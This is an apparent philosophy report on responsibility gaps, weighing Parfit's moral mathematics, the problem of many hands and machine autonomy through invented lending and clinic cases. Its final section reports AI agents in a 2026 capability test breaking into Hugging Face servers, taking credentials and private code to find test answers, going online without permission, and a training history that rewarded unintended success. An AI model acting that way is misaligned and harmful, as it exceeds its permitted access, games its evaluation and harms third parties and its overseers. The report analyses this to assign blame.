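The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a city like Los Angeles in which many drivers fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. Many people suffer from the smog, but no single driver makes a noticeable difference. Each driver is tempted to conclude that he has done nothing wrong.

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, treats this as an error in arithmetic. In his best-known illustration, many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and an equal number of helpers each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry the water to the men and divide it equally among them. If there are 1,000 of each, one helper's pint gives every man a thousandth of a pint, which he would hardly notice. But together the men still receive a whole pint from that helper, and it would be absurd to say that the helper has no reason to pour it in. Tiny harms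 add up in the same way.

Some philosophers doubt that this works for pain. If a victim can't tell that his pain has become worse, perhaps it hasn't. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that we should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but finds his three main arguments for this highly questionable. She had in mind the people whom the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak affected only slightly. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, grants that the point is disputed and notes that the doubt doesn't arise if the harms are small but noticeable. If each of a million commuters makes all the others a second late, for instance, the lost time is real.

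Parfit rejects another explanation, that each polluter acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together does great harm. He imagines a group of torturers, each of whom presses a button that makes many victims' pain imperceptibly worse. One day, the torturers are on holiday and a visiting nephew presses a button. The machines are already at half power, and his uncle tells him that this is only because of a flash of lightning. The nephew belongs to a group if the uncle is lying and other people have been pressing buttons; otherwise, he is acting alone. The victims suffer equally in both cases, and Parfit thinks the objection to pressing the button is equally strong.

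If Parfit is right, tiny shares do not by themselves produce a gap. Someone who does a very small harm to each of a great many people may have done a great deal of harm, and the individual harms add up to the whole. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that it would sometimes be permissible to kill such a person to protect the victims. A driver in the smoggy city may have an ordinary excuse, such as not knowing that the purifier was broken or being unable to afford the repair.

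It matters, though, whether a small act does any harm. Galvin and Harris (2014) treat climate change as a case in which a single car ride does none, because its emissions are too diffuse, while millions of rides together are calamitous. In Parfit's example, every pint helps while the cart has room. Once it is full, another pint only makes it overflow, so the next helper has no reason to pour hers in. The excuse that one's own contribution changes nothing is a bad one until the cart is full and a much better one afterwards.

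### When each person knows only a part

Many-hands harms can also happen because the information needed to foresee them is split among several people. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but did not challenge the *Vincennes* because their captains assumed that its sophisticated Aegis defence system was providing information the other ships lacked.

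Each captain's reasoning made some sense given what he knew. But their ignorance differed from the developer's in the clinic case, where no expert could have predicted the failure. Here, people on two ships knew the crucial fact, and a short radio message might have saved the passengers.

Something similar was true of the Therac-25. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* points out that unreported accidents don't help prevent later ones, and that an operator can't see a patient in trouble if someone has unplugged the camera in the treatment room. A hospital that had heard about the earlier overdoses would have had good reason to stop using the machine.

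This kind of ignorance is less often innocent than it looks, because somebody usually could have passed the information on. Thompson makes this point about the official commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which decided not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson complains that the commission's report falls back on the passive voice, with phrases such as "information was not shared". Such phrases could easily lead readers to believe that no particular person had failed to share information.

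Sometimes, however, nobody has a duty to share information. Each lender knew its own plans and had no obvious reason to tell its competitors, and it would have been odd for them to ask. A regulator who saw all 80 plans in advance could have predicted that the district would lose its credit, but no individual lender could.

### When nobody could have changed the result

Even if the lenders had known more, each could still say that the district would have lost its credit whatever that lender did. The harm begins when 60 lenders tighten, and 80 did. If any one of them had left its pass mark alone, 79 would still have tightened.

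Under the usual legal test of causation, a defendant caused a harm if it would not have happened "but for" what the defendant did. None of the 80 lenders caused the loss by this test. Any 21 of them together did, because if those 21 had not tightened, only 59 would have, and the district would have kept its credit. But it isn't obvious that 21 lenders who never spoke to one another can be treated as one defendant.

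Thompson modifies the but-for test because it would clear everyone of responsibility in such cases. Following the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, he counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. This works well when two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, because each bullet would have been necessary without the other. It works less well for the lenders, at least if read literally, because no lender's decision was sufficient, so there is no other sufficient act to remove.

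The test that Porter and colleagues recommend, which asks only whether an act was a necessary part of some sufficient set, works better here and counts all 80 lenders as causes. (This assumes they tightened at about the same time. If the first 60 had done so in spring, and the district had lost its credit by summer, a lender that followed in autumn could only have helped to prolong the loss.)

Under this test, everyone who contributed counts as a cause again, but the test doesn't measure how much each is responsible for. Each lender counts as a cause in the same way whether 60, 80 or 100 lenders tighten.

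None of this depends on computers, since all the numbers would stay the same if every lender had a clerk apply its scoring rule by hand.

### What one lender should have expected

Parfit thinks we should judge whether someone is to blame by what she had reason to believe when she acted. He imagines ten miners trapped by a flood in one of two shafts, with no way of telling which, and three gates that could be closed. Closing the first saves all ten if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine in either case. Because the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, closing the first or second gate would save five on average. One should obviously close the third, even though one of the other two would certainly have saved all ten.

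To apply this to a lender, we need the chance that its decision settles the matter. That happens only if exactly 59 of the other 99 lenders tighten, so that it becomes the 60th. Suppose the lender is confident that between 35 and 84 of the others will tighten, and considers each of those 50 numbers equally likely. Its chance of being the deciding lender is then one in 50, or 2%. If losing credit would cost the district $8 million, the expected harm of tightening is 2% of that, or $160,000.

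If a higher pass mark would save this lender only $50,000 in bad loans, it ought to keep its current pass mark, assuming the district's losses matter as much as its own. It can't excuse itself afterwards by pointing out that 79 other lenders also tightened, because it didn't know they would.

If the lender now learns that interest rates have gone up and that each of the other firms has an 80% chance of tightening, independently of the rest, it should expect about 79 of them to tighten. The chance that exactly 59 do is roughly two in a million. The expected harm falls from $160,000 to about $14, so tightening to save $50,000 looks reasonable.

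So a lender's excuse that its own decision made no difference can be good or bad, depending on what it had reason to believe about the other lenders. The lender also has to know that a threshold exists. If no one in the trade had reason to suspect that slightly higher pass marks could cut off a whole district, neither figure was available to the lender, and its real excuse is ignorance.

Parfit rejects the simpler approach of dividing the $8 million equally, which would make each of the 80 lenders responsible for $100,000. He calls this the share-of-the-total view. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, by Bentham's Bulldog, quotes one of Parfit's counterexamples, a rescue that will save 100 people if you and three others all take part, and nobody if any of you stays away. Alternatively, you could save 50 other people by yourself. On the share-of-the-total view, joining the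 rescue would count as saving only 25 people, so you should save the 50 instead, even though the 100 would then die.

The differences that individuals make can therefore add up to more than the total difference made by the group. Each of the four rescuers makes a difference of 100 lives, although there are only 100 people to save. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell, 2021) also lists ignoring small chances among the mistakes Parfit identified. A two-in-a-million chance is too small to worry about when $8 million is at stake, but not when the decision might kill everyone on Earth.

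### Whether a group can be to blame when its members are not

A natural objection is that someone with a small share in a great harm has still done something wrong, and Parfit agreed in his 1984 chapter. He argued that the two gunmen each act wrongly because together they kill the victim, even though neither makes any difference to whether he dies. In his view, an act that does no harm by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm.

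Four years later he withdrew the argument, saying that "the mistake was mine". He still thinks that the gunmen are to blame, but for what each did individually. If neither knew about the other, each tried to commit murder. If they planned it together, each encouraged the other to shoot. He therefore sees no need to appeal to their membership in a murderous pair to explain why they are to blame.

Other philosophers disagree about which version was right. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their effects, are not mistaken to look at one act at a time. Ben Eggleston sides with the earlier Parfit, but thinks Parfit's argument implies that merely taking part can matter morally. That would be awkward for Parfit, because his reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view seem to rule it out.

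If blame depends on what people had reason to believe, it cannot depend on how things turned out. A lender that took a 2% chance of ruining a district is equally to blame whether 80 lenders tightened or only 50 did and nothing happened. Parfit accepts this but admits that our feelings don't match it. A father running upstairs after leaving his baby in the bath will feel that he doesn't yet know how badly he has acted.

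The lenders also provide a way of checking Thompson's claim that the harm exceeds the sum of the individual faults. If each of the 80 lenders wrongly took a 2% chance of causing the loss, their expected harms add up to $12.8 million, which is more than the district lost. Blame isn't measured in dollars, but on these figures it's hard to see what is missing. If each was rightly confident that the others would tighten, the expected harms come to only about $1,100, against a loss of $8 million. Here Thompson seems to be right. (Michael Zimmerman would question the sum itself, since he doesn't think that people who share responsibility must each have only a part of it.)

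In the confident version, each lender did what was reasonable on its evidence. Together they saved $4 million in bad loans and cost the district $8 million. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart would ask whether the lenders are responsible as a group. Their book, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, says the problem of many hands arises when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it. Philip Pettit describes how this might happen in a committee, where majority votes on several questions can commit the committee to a decision that every member opposes.

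In Parfit's later view, a group cannot deserve blame if each of its members is blameless, because "blame attaches only to individuals". He allows that a group can act wrongly in the sense that its members could together have produced a better result, but he thinks this implies no blame for anyone.

Van de Poel and his colleagues count people as a collective even if they have no board, common plan or shared aim, as long as we could reasonably expect them to organise themselves to prevent a harm. It is debatable whether the lenders qualify. If 21 of them had held back, it would have cost them $50,000 each, or about $1 million in total, and the district would have kept $8 million. Perhaps one of them should have called a meeting, but competitors who meet to agree on whom they will lend to may well be breaking the law.

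## Whether the two gaps are one problem

The patient's family and the people of the district could both complain that they have suffered a serious harm for which nobody seems to deserve enough blame. Some philosophers think the two complaints have the same source, and that AI has only added new examples of a problem large organisations had already created. If they are right, there is little point in distinguishing the machine-autonomy gap from the many-hands gap.

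### An old gap with a new cause

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the gap in blame, which they call the culpability gap, predates learning machines, because bureaucracies and companies were already producing it through the problem of many hands. Their main example is a car with an automated driving system. One firm makes the car, a second supplies its digital systems, and a third develops the machine learning. Other drivers contribute data, and separate agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. If the car has an avoidable crash, each party may have a good excuse, because none could reasonably have predicted or prevented it.

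They do think that learning makes a difference. A car that changes its behaviour as it collects data is harder to predict, and even its designers may be unable to follow its reasoning. They claim that AI makes an existing gap more visible by producing new versions of it.

One can accept all of this and still treat the two mechanisms as distinct. They can produce the same kind of gap, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. The history of bureaucracies shows that dispersed human contribution can produce a gap without a learning machine, but it leaves open whether a learning machine can produce one without many contributors.

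The developer's excuse is also older than learning machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept the same from AI, provided that makers keep the risk of failure as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that it is still an open question whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. Either way, the excuse of a careful engineer whose bridge collapses doesn't depend on how many people helped her.

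Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are at least four responsibility gaps, which concern culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Moral accountability fails when people can't explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor relies on an AI diagnosis she doesn't understand. Public accountability fails when citizens can't get an explanation from public bodies. In some US states, for instance, private contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain the mistakes of the systems they had built for allocating welfare benefits. Active responsibility fails when the people who build or use AI don't see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to act on it. A manager may sincerely believe that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern, and a soldier may know the law but give in to pressure from his superiors.

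Da Silva doubts that these four are a single problem. They have different causes, and solving the other three could leave the mismatch in blame unchanged.

Still, the classification shows how the two invented cases differ. The developer can explain everything she did, but nobody can explain why the system stopped noticing one kind of tumour. The lenders can explain their rules completely. They lack something closer to active responsibility, since none of them regarded the district's supply of credit as its concern, whereas the developer knew that missed tumours were hers.

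### Llorca Albareda's reduction

Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the gap* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the AI gap always reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the problem of collective agency, depending on what kind of agent we take an AI system to be. Llorca Albareda's earlier conference abstract, *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), distinguishes three possibilities.

Llorca Albareda argues that if an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it in terms of collectives that are themselves responsible, as many philosophers think companies and states are. If the system can't bear responsibility, whether or not it is a moral agent, Llorca Albareda thinks the gap is an instance of many hands, presumably because only humans are left to hold responsible, and many of them help make and run a modern AI system.

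On this view, AI gives people some new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used to train algorithms. It also has a greater impact than other technologies because AI systems are more numerous and widespread. But Llorca Albareda thinks ethicists have paid too little attention to where the ethics of AI ends and other fields begin. A new technology tends to get its own branch of ethics, and its problems then look newer than they are.

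That may be a fair description of the field, but the argument has a weak step. If a machine can't bear responsibility, then only people can, but it doesn't follow that many people are involved. The developer in the clinic, for example, works alone. And even where there are many people, their number may not be what excuses them. Suppose 50 equally careful engineers had built her system. Each could say that no expert could have foreseen the failure, and that excuse would be just as good if the engineer had worked alone.

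It is also unclear why a machine that *could* bear responsibility would raise a problem about collectives, since we could presumably blame it by itself.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* similarly presents many hands as another way of thinking about the gap for AI agents. When several agents interact, they may together do something that no single instruction called for. Even one agent acts on a mixture of the developer's instructions, the user's request, text it has generated itself, and what its tools and other agents return.

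But most of the "hands" in this description are machines or pieces of text. Suppose one person writes all the instructions and runs a hundred agents herself, and the agents together do something nobody could have foreseen. She is the only person involved, and she has the same excuse as the developer in the clinic. The interaction among her agents is part of what made them unpredictable. If instead a hundred people each run one perfectly predictable agent, and the harm comes from the combination, each of them is in the position of a lender. Calling both cases "many hands" hides this difference.

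### Taking the two mechanisms apart

The invented cases provide a more direct argument against the reduction:

1. In the clinic, one person makes every decision, so her excuse can't be that responsibility is spread across many people.
2. In the lending case, every rule does exactly what its owner expects, so the lenders' excuse can't be that a machine behaved unpredictably.
3. So each mechanism can operate without the other.

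Changing the cases one feature at a time confirms this. If the developer had used a short list of fixed rules that she could read and check, she would lose most of her excuse. Hiring 99 colleagues to help her would not change her excuse, as long as they too could not have foreseen the failure. In the lenders' case, if one bank owned all 80 firms and raised all their pass marks at once, it would know about every change and control whether the district kept its credit. It could no longer say that its decision made no difference, and it would be to blame if it should have known how much credit the district needed. Giving the lenders more sophisticated but equally predictable software would change nothing.

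The argument holds even if neither case is a real responsibility gap. Someone who regards the patient's death as a tragedy like any other, and thinks the lenders did nothing wrong, can still agree that the developer and the lenders are excused for different reasons. The argument is also consistent with the two mechanisms usually occurring together, as they do in the automated car.

Da Silva argues that the problem of many hands and responsibility gaps may not coincide. Climate change is a standard example of many hands, but philosophers have said that it produces a *duty* gap. A responsibility gap also doesn't need many people. He cites one version of Philip Pettit's committee case, in which three people at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund new safety measures. The committee votes separately on three questions and will cut pay only if a majority says yes to each.

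Suppose the questions are whether the danger is serious, whether the measures would work, and whether the staff can afford the cut. Each member says no to a different question and yes to the other two:

| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Affordable? | Own view of the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
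| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |

The staff lose part of their pay because of a decision that all three members opposed, and each member can prove it with a voting record.

Da Silva compares many hands with responsibility gaps in general, so his point doesn't by itself separate many hands from machine autonomy. But the committee does show that "many" is misleading, since three people are enough if their choices combine in a way that lets each of them disown the result.

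*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports that Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied settings like this committee. They proved that a procedure that leaves no responsibility gap, and doesn't divide responsibility in a way they call fragmentation, must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision. Putting one person in charge removes the committee members' excuse, since a dictator can't plead that the others outvoted her. But the developer in the clinic is already a dictator in this sense, since she alone decides how to build, test and run the system, and she still has an excuse.

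### Can a reductionist explain the one-developer case?

Someone who thinks the AI gap is always a many-hands gap might answer that nobody really works alone. The developer bought chips that other people designed and used code that other people wrote. Radiologists may have labelled the scans she trained the system on, and the clinic's managers decided to use it. Llorca Albareda's emphasis on databases fits this reply, because large datasets are usually the work of thousands of people.

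This is true of practically every real AI system, so pure one-developer cases are probably rare. But it doesn't explain her excuse. Suppose the chips worked, the code was sound and the radiologists labelled every scan correctly. Even if we counted all these people as contributors and pooled everything they knew, we still wouldn't learn that the system was going to stop noticing this kind of tumour. By contrast, pooling what the lenders knew would have revealed that the district was about to lose its credit.

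Another possible answer, counting the machine as a second contributor that shares the responsibility, runs into Matthias's problem again because a program can't bear any responsibility. If half of it is assigned to the program, half the blame is missing, whereas in Matthias's case all of it is.

The reductionist could also say that there is no gap in the clinic to explain. Gong (2025) proposes that when no one seems to be responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should go primarily to whoever voluntarily and intentionally exercised the earlier control that made the situation uncontrolled, and who also expected to benefit personally from doing so. Gong thinks that in theory every responsibility gap involves at least one such person.

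The developer seems to meet both conditions, since she chose to let the system keep learning and the clinic presumably paid her. But it would be strange if her responsibility depended on being paid, because a developer who gave the same system to a charity hospital would then escape responsibility for the same choice. The rule also concerns how to *allocate* responsibility, and whether the developer deserves blame is a separate question.

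Gong's rule fits the lenders much less well. Each lender expected to save money and so meets the second condition, but none of them made the situation uncontrolled, because nobody had ever controlled whether the district had credit. The rule therefore identifies the developer but no lender, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the two cases have the same problem.

So a reductionist can deal with the one-developer case only by saying that it contains no responsibility gap, which is reasonable for the clinic. But the reductionist must then give up the claim that the AI gap *is* the problem of many hands, and claim instead that AI leaves a gap only where many people are involved. That is harder to defend in Sparrow's bombing case. In a one-person version, a single engineer both builds the aircraft and sends it into battle, after taking every reasonable precaution, and it deliberately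 kills men who are trying to surrender. Anyone who thinks the original version leaves a responsibility gap would probably think this one does too.

### What machines and organisations have in common

Llorca Albareda's alternative to many hands was collective agency, which resembles the AI case more closely. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare autonomous machines with what they call collective agents, such as companies, universities and states. Both are artefacts that people create and maintain, and both can act in ways that no person involved decided on. A company can do this because of its voting rules, as in the committee example, and an autonomous machine can because nobody supervises it.

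Autonomous machines and organisations differ in an important way in how people contribute to what they do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call people who contribute directly to an agent's decisions and actions its *operators*, and people who make these possible its *enablers*. A police force has both, since its officers are operators and whoever draws up the rota is an enabler. An autonomous machine has enablers, such as its designers, manufacturers and regulators, but no operators. The suspected gap with machines therefore arises because people no longer take part directly in the decisions. In organisations people still do, and the suspected gap arises because each person's failing may be too slight to deserve much blame.

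The other difference is whether the artificial agent can take the blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assume for the sake of argument that organisations can respond to moral reasons and that machines can't. If so, we can close a gap by blaming the organisation, but a gap involving a machine remains. They think this explains why philosophers who study groups are fairly relaxed about responsibility gaps, while some who study AI want to ban certain machines.

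The philosopher David Copp argues that if an organisation does something wrong and every member has a good excuse, the organisation itself must be a moral agent, because it is hard to believe that nobody is to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that the same reasoning would make machines moral agents too, unless machines were less plausible candidates to begin with. They also think Copp draws his conclusion too quickly, since an organisation might respond only to its own interests and never to moral reasons. It would then be exempt from blame, however strongly we felt that somebody ought to be blamed.

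Their own view is that neither kind of gap exists, because the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They argue roughly as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
4. But in a responsibility gap, blame is fitting and it is impossible to attribute it.

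The second premise is open to doubt. A man who has gambled away money he owed to a friend seems to have a reason to repay it, even though he can't. The argument also has less force against the mismatch definition, which requires only that a harm *seems* to call for more responsibility than anyone can bear. In any case, the argument applies to machines and organisations in the same way, so we can't use it to determine whether people believe in the two gaps for the same reason.

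Veluwenkamp and Hindriks offer a single diagnosis for both settings. They imagine an industrial plant whose safety officers and managers fail to put some crucial safety measures in place. A machine breaks down and injures a worker. The people running the plant that day have an excuse, because safety measures weren't their job, but the officers and managers are indirectly to blame. If a self-driving car has an accident because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame in the same way.

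In both cases, they say, the artificial agent has a *control gap*, meaning that the control it has falls short of the moral control it should have or at least imitate. A machine might have one because nobody trained it to handle unexpected events, and a company might have one because it grew quickly and kept an outdated management structure. Such an agent exposes other people to an unacceptable risk, and its enablers have a duty to prevent this.

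This is the most convincing way to treat the two problems as one, and it probably fits many real accidents. But it leaves out both pure cases. The lenders are not a collective agent, so they have no designers or managers who could have given them a better structure. In the clinic, if the developer took every reasonable precaution and the remaining risk was acceptable, there was no control gap and the patient's death was an accident.

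### Too many people to hold answerable

Kiener also treats both mechanisms together, but he thinks the trouble is that too many people are responsible. In a talk abstract, Kiener (2023) lists the problem of many hands among the reasons scholars expect AI to create responsibility gaps. He replies that many agents, including collectives, are responsible when AI causes harm.

Kiener's argument starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver would still wrong the parents if he shrugged the death off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

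Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*, because it doesn't depend on fault. A person is strictly answerable for a harm if two clauses are true:

- **Causation:** the person caused the harm or contributed causally to it.
- **Obligation:** the person already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and failed to, that same reason now counts in favour of the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver fulfilled his obligation to guard against hitting people, but a child is dead, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do.

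Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. David Shoemaker, for instance, denies that the driver is answerable for the death, because it doesn't reflect any judgement of his. One could also say that the driver owes the parents sympathy and an account of what happened without being responsible for the death. Kiener (2025) has since written a book about the case, which he presents as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true.

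AI usually involves far more people than one driver, so Kiener has to explain what happens when causes combine. He imagines Carol, who develops the software of a self-driving car, and Dan, who operates it. An anomaly in Carol's software and a setting Dan chose each make the car speed up, and either would have been enough to cause the crash. Kiener thinks both are fully responsible. He quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Someone can be fully responsible without being *solely* responsible, and the presence of another culprit is not an excuse. But if Dan's setting causes the crash, and Carol's faulty backup system would have caused it only if his setting hadn't, Dan alone has to answer for it.

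In another version, the crash happens only because Carol and Dan both contribute to it. Carol's software misclassifies a brief gap in the fog as clear weather and speeds up, and Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. Sara Bernstein argues that people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution, because each person is responsible only for the part of the outcome that they cause. Kiener accepts this conclusion but rejects her reason for it. If two bullets are jointly needed to kill a man, each gunman partly causes the death, but neither causes a part of it, because a death has no parts.

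It is also unclear how to measure a contribution. If causing something means transferring energy to it, a gunman whose bullet was enough to kill by itself contributed more than one whose bullet could kill only together with others. If causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, the first gunman contributed less, because the victim would have died without his shot. Kiener doesn't have to settle this, because he thinks a person either is answerable or isn't. The size of a contribution can affect how strong the duty to answer is, and perhaps whom the victims should approach first, but even a tiny contribution is enough to make someone answerable.

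If Kiener is right, having many hands doesn't dilute answerability. But his two clauses apply differently to the developer and the lenders. The developer meets both: she set up the system that missed the tumour, and anyone who makes a diagnostic system has an obligation to guard against missed tumours. So there is no gap in answerability in the clinic, but no abundance either, because only she has to answer. The abundance Kiener finds in AI comes from the number of people who usually work on it, not from the machine's autonomy.

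The lenders are harder to fit into Kiener's account. He discusses causes that are each sufficient for a harm and causes that are each necessary for it, and a single lender's decision was neither. His general view that any causal contribution is enough would presumably cover the lenders, but it is doubtful that they meet the obligation clause. A lender should deal honestly with its applicants, but it isn't clear that a small firm has an obligation to guard against a whole district losing access to credit. Kiener claims only that meeting the clauses is sufficient for being answerable, so the lenders might be answerable on some other ground, but his argument doesn't show that they are.

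Kiener thinks that even when many people are answerable, holding all of them answerable is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He thinks someone who volunteers to take responsibility can help, because the others then have permission to hold that person answerable.

Neither half of the dilemma seems inescapable. A regulator could easily write to 80 lenders and ask each to explain its decision, and official inquiries often question many witnesses. Questioning everyone would be harder if a system had thousands of contributors, but Kiener's own remark about whom to approach first suggests that it would be fair to start with the people who contributed most.

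A more serious worry is that answers are not blame, so the gap in blame may remain. Kiener replies that there is a gap only if blame is needed. If we had a fair and workable system for making people answer, and blamed those whose answers revealed a fault, he doesn't see what further blame anyone would need. This is quite persuasive for the clinic, where a full and honest account from the developer may be all the family can reasonably ask for. It is less persuasive for Sparrow's bombing, because the relatives of the dead soldiers may reasonably want more than an engineer's assurance that she was careful.

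Finally, suppose the lenders do have to answer to the regulator, and each was rightly confident that the others would tighten lending. The regulator would then receive 80 satisfactory explanations. Perhaps nobody would need to blame the lenders, but people in the district would still be unable to borrow.

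## Telling the two gaps apart in real cases

When an accident involves both an unpredictable machine and many contributors, we need a way to tell which factor, if either, explains why nobody seems to bear enough blame.

### Two tests

The two tests below were devised for this report and are not an established method. The first draws on Himmelreich's comparison of the machine with a human who did the same thing.

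In the replacement test, we leave the people as they were and replace the machine with either a tool whose behavior its users could have predicted or a human who does what the machine did. Then we ask whether someone becomes responsible who wasn't before.

In the merging test, we leave the machine as it was and imagine that all the contributors were one person, who knew everything any of them knew and controlled everything any of them controlled. We again ask whether someone becomes responsible.

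| Replacing the machine | Merging the people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone becomes responsible | No change | Machine-autonomy gap |
| No change | Someone becomes responsible | Many-hands gap |
| Someone becomes responsible | Someone becomes responsible | Both |
| No change | No change | Neither, unless making both changes at once makes someone responsible |

"Neither" can mean that someone is already sufficiently to blame, so there is no gap to explain, or that the harm is an accident for which nobody would be to blame however we changed the case.

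The last row has an exception because people can have two excuses that are each sufficient alone. Removing one leaves the other, so neither change makes a difference by itself, even though both mechanisms are at work. The but-for test has the same problem when two gunmen fire at once. The solution is to make both changes together.

For the lenders, only merging makes someone responsible, so any gap is a many-hands gap. In the clinic, merging changes nothing, and the result of replacement depends on what replaces the machine. With a fixed list of rules, the developer would lose her excuse, which shows that she is excused because the machine is unpredictable. But a radiologist who made the same mistake would probably be blameless, so the developer's excuse may not create a gap.

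### Automated driving

Suppose the automated car that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, which involves several firms and public agencies, fails to brake for a cyclist at sunset and kills her. We can't tell from these facts alone which gap there is, if any.

Perhaps the maker knows that low sun sometimes blinds the front camera. The software firm knows that its program treats the road as clear when the camera detects nothing. The road agency knows that hundreds of cyclists cross one junction where cars drive straight into the setting sun. The program is already predictable, so replacing it with another predictable tool wouldn't close the gap. But one person who knew all three facts would have expected the crash. This is a many-hands gap, unless one of the three should have told the others. The two firms probably should have told each other, since they were building a car together.

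Suppose instead that they did share everything, but the car kept learning from other drivers' data until it stopped treating one type of bicycle as an obstacle, for reasons nobody could have discovered in time. Merging them would add nothing, because they have already pooled their knowledge. But if engineers had been able to read the program's rules, someone should have caught the error. Any gap here is therefore a machine-autonomy gap.

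In a third version, the car learns in the same way, but each party has noticed something odd. The maker's test driver reported one case of late braking, the software firm found one mislabelled bicycle, and the agency received one complaint. Each looks like noise on its own, but together they point to the fault. Either change is now enough to make someone responsible, so the case involves both mechanisms. If the maker had seen the car ignore bicycles in a test and sold it anyway, the maker would be to blame without either change, and the case would involve neither mechanism.

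The person in the driving seat complicates the question of responsibility. She is at fault if she was told to watch the road and fell asleep, whatever the companies knew, but not if the maker told her she could read a book. The case is harder when her job is to watch a car that has driven flawlessly for months. Few people can stay alert under those conditions, so some of the blame for her lapse arguably belongs to whoever designed a safety system that relies on her attention.

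### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual restrictions switched off, and the models had searched for the answers to the test.

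The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

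A co-founder of Hugging Face said OpenAI had contacted the company to take responsibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. But a company can accept that the agents were its own without accepting blame for what they did. OpenAI's announcement describes the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and willing to go to "extreme lengths". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such language takes some of the pressure off OpenAI, since "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards".

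If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, the employee would clearly be to blame. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks US hacking law would probably cover such acts by a person. In this respect the breach is more like Sparrow's bombing than a missed tumour. The replacement test therefore points to a machine-autonomy gap, unless someone at OpenAI is already sufficiently to blame.

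That is doubtful. According to Axios's summary of OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have reinforced the behaviour, since it had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by unintended means. The company wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. People at OpenAI had seen this kind of failure and could have stopped the test, even if nobody expected the agents to end up at Hugging Face.

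Merging helps a little, because someone who had watched the agents go online in May and was then on call in June would have had a weaker excuse for letting the test go on. So dispersal may partly explain why it is hard to find an employee who deserves much blame. Dispersal doesn't excuse OpenAI, because a company is supposed to make sure that warnings reach the staff who need them.

### The Australian Medicare breach

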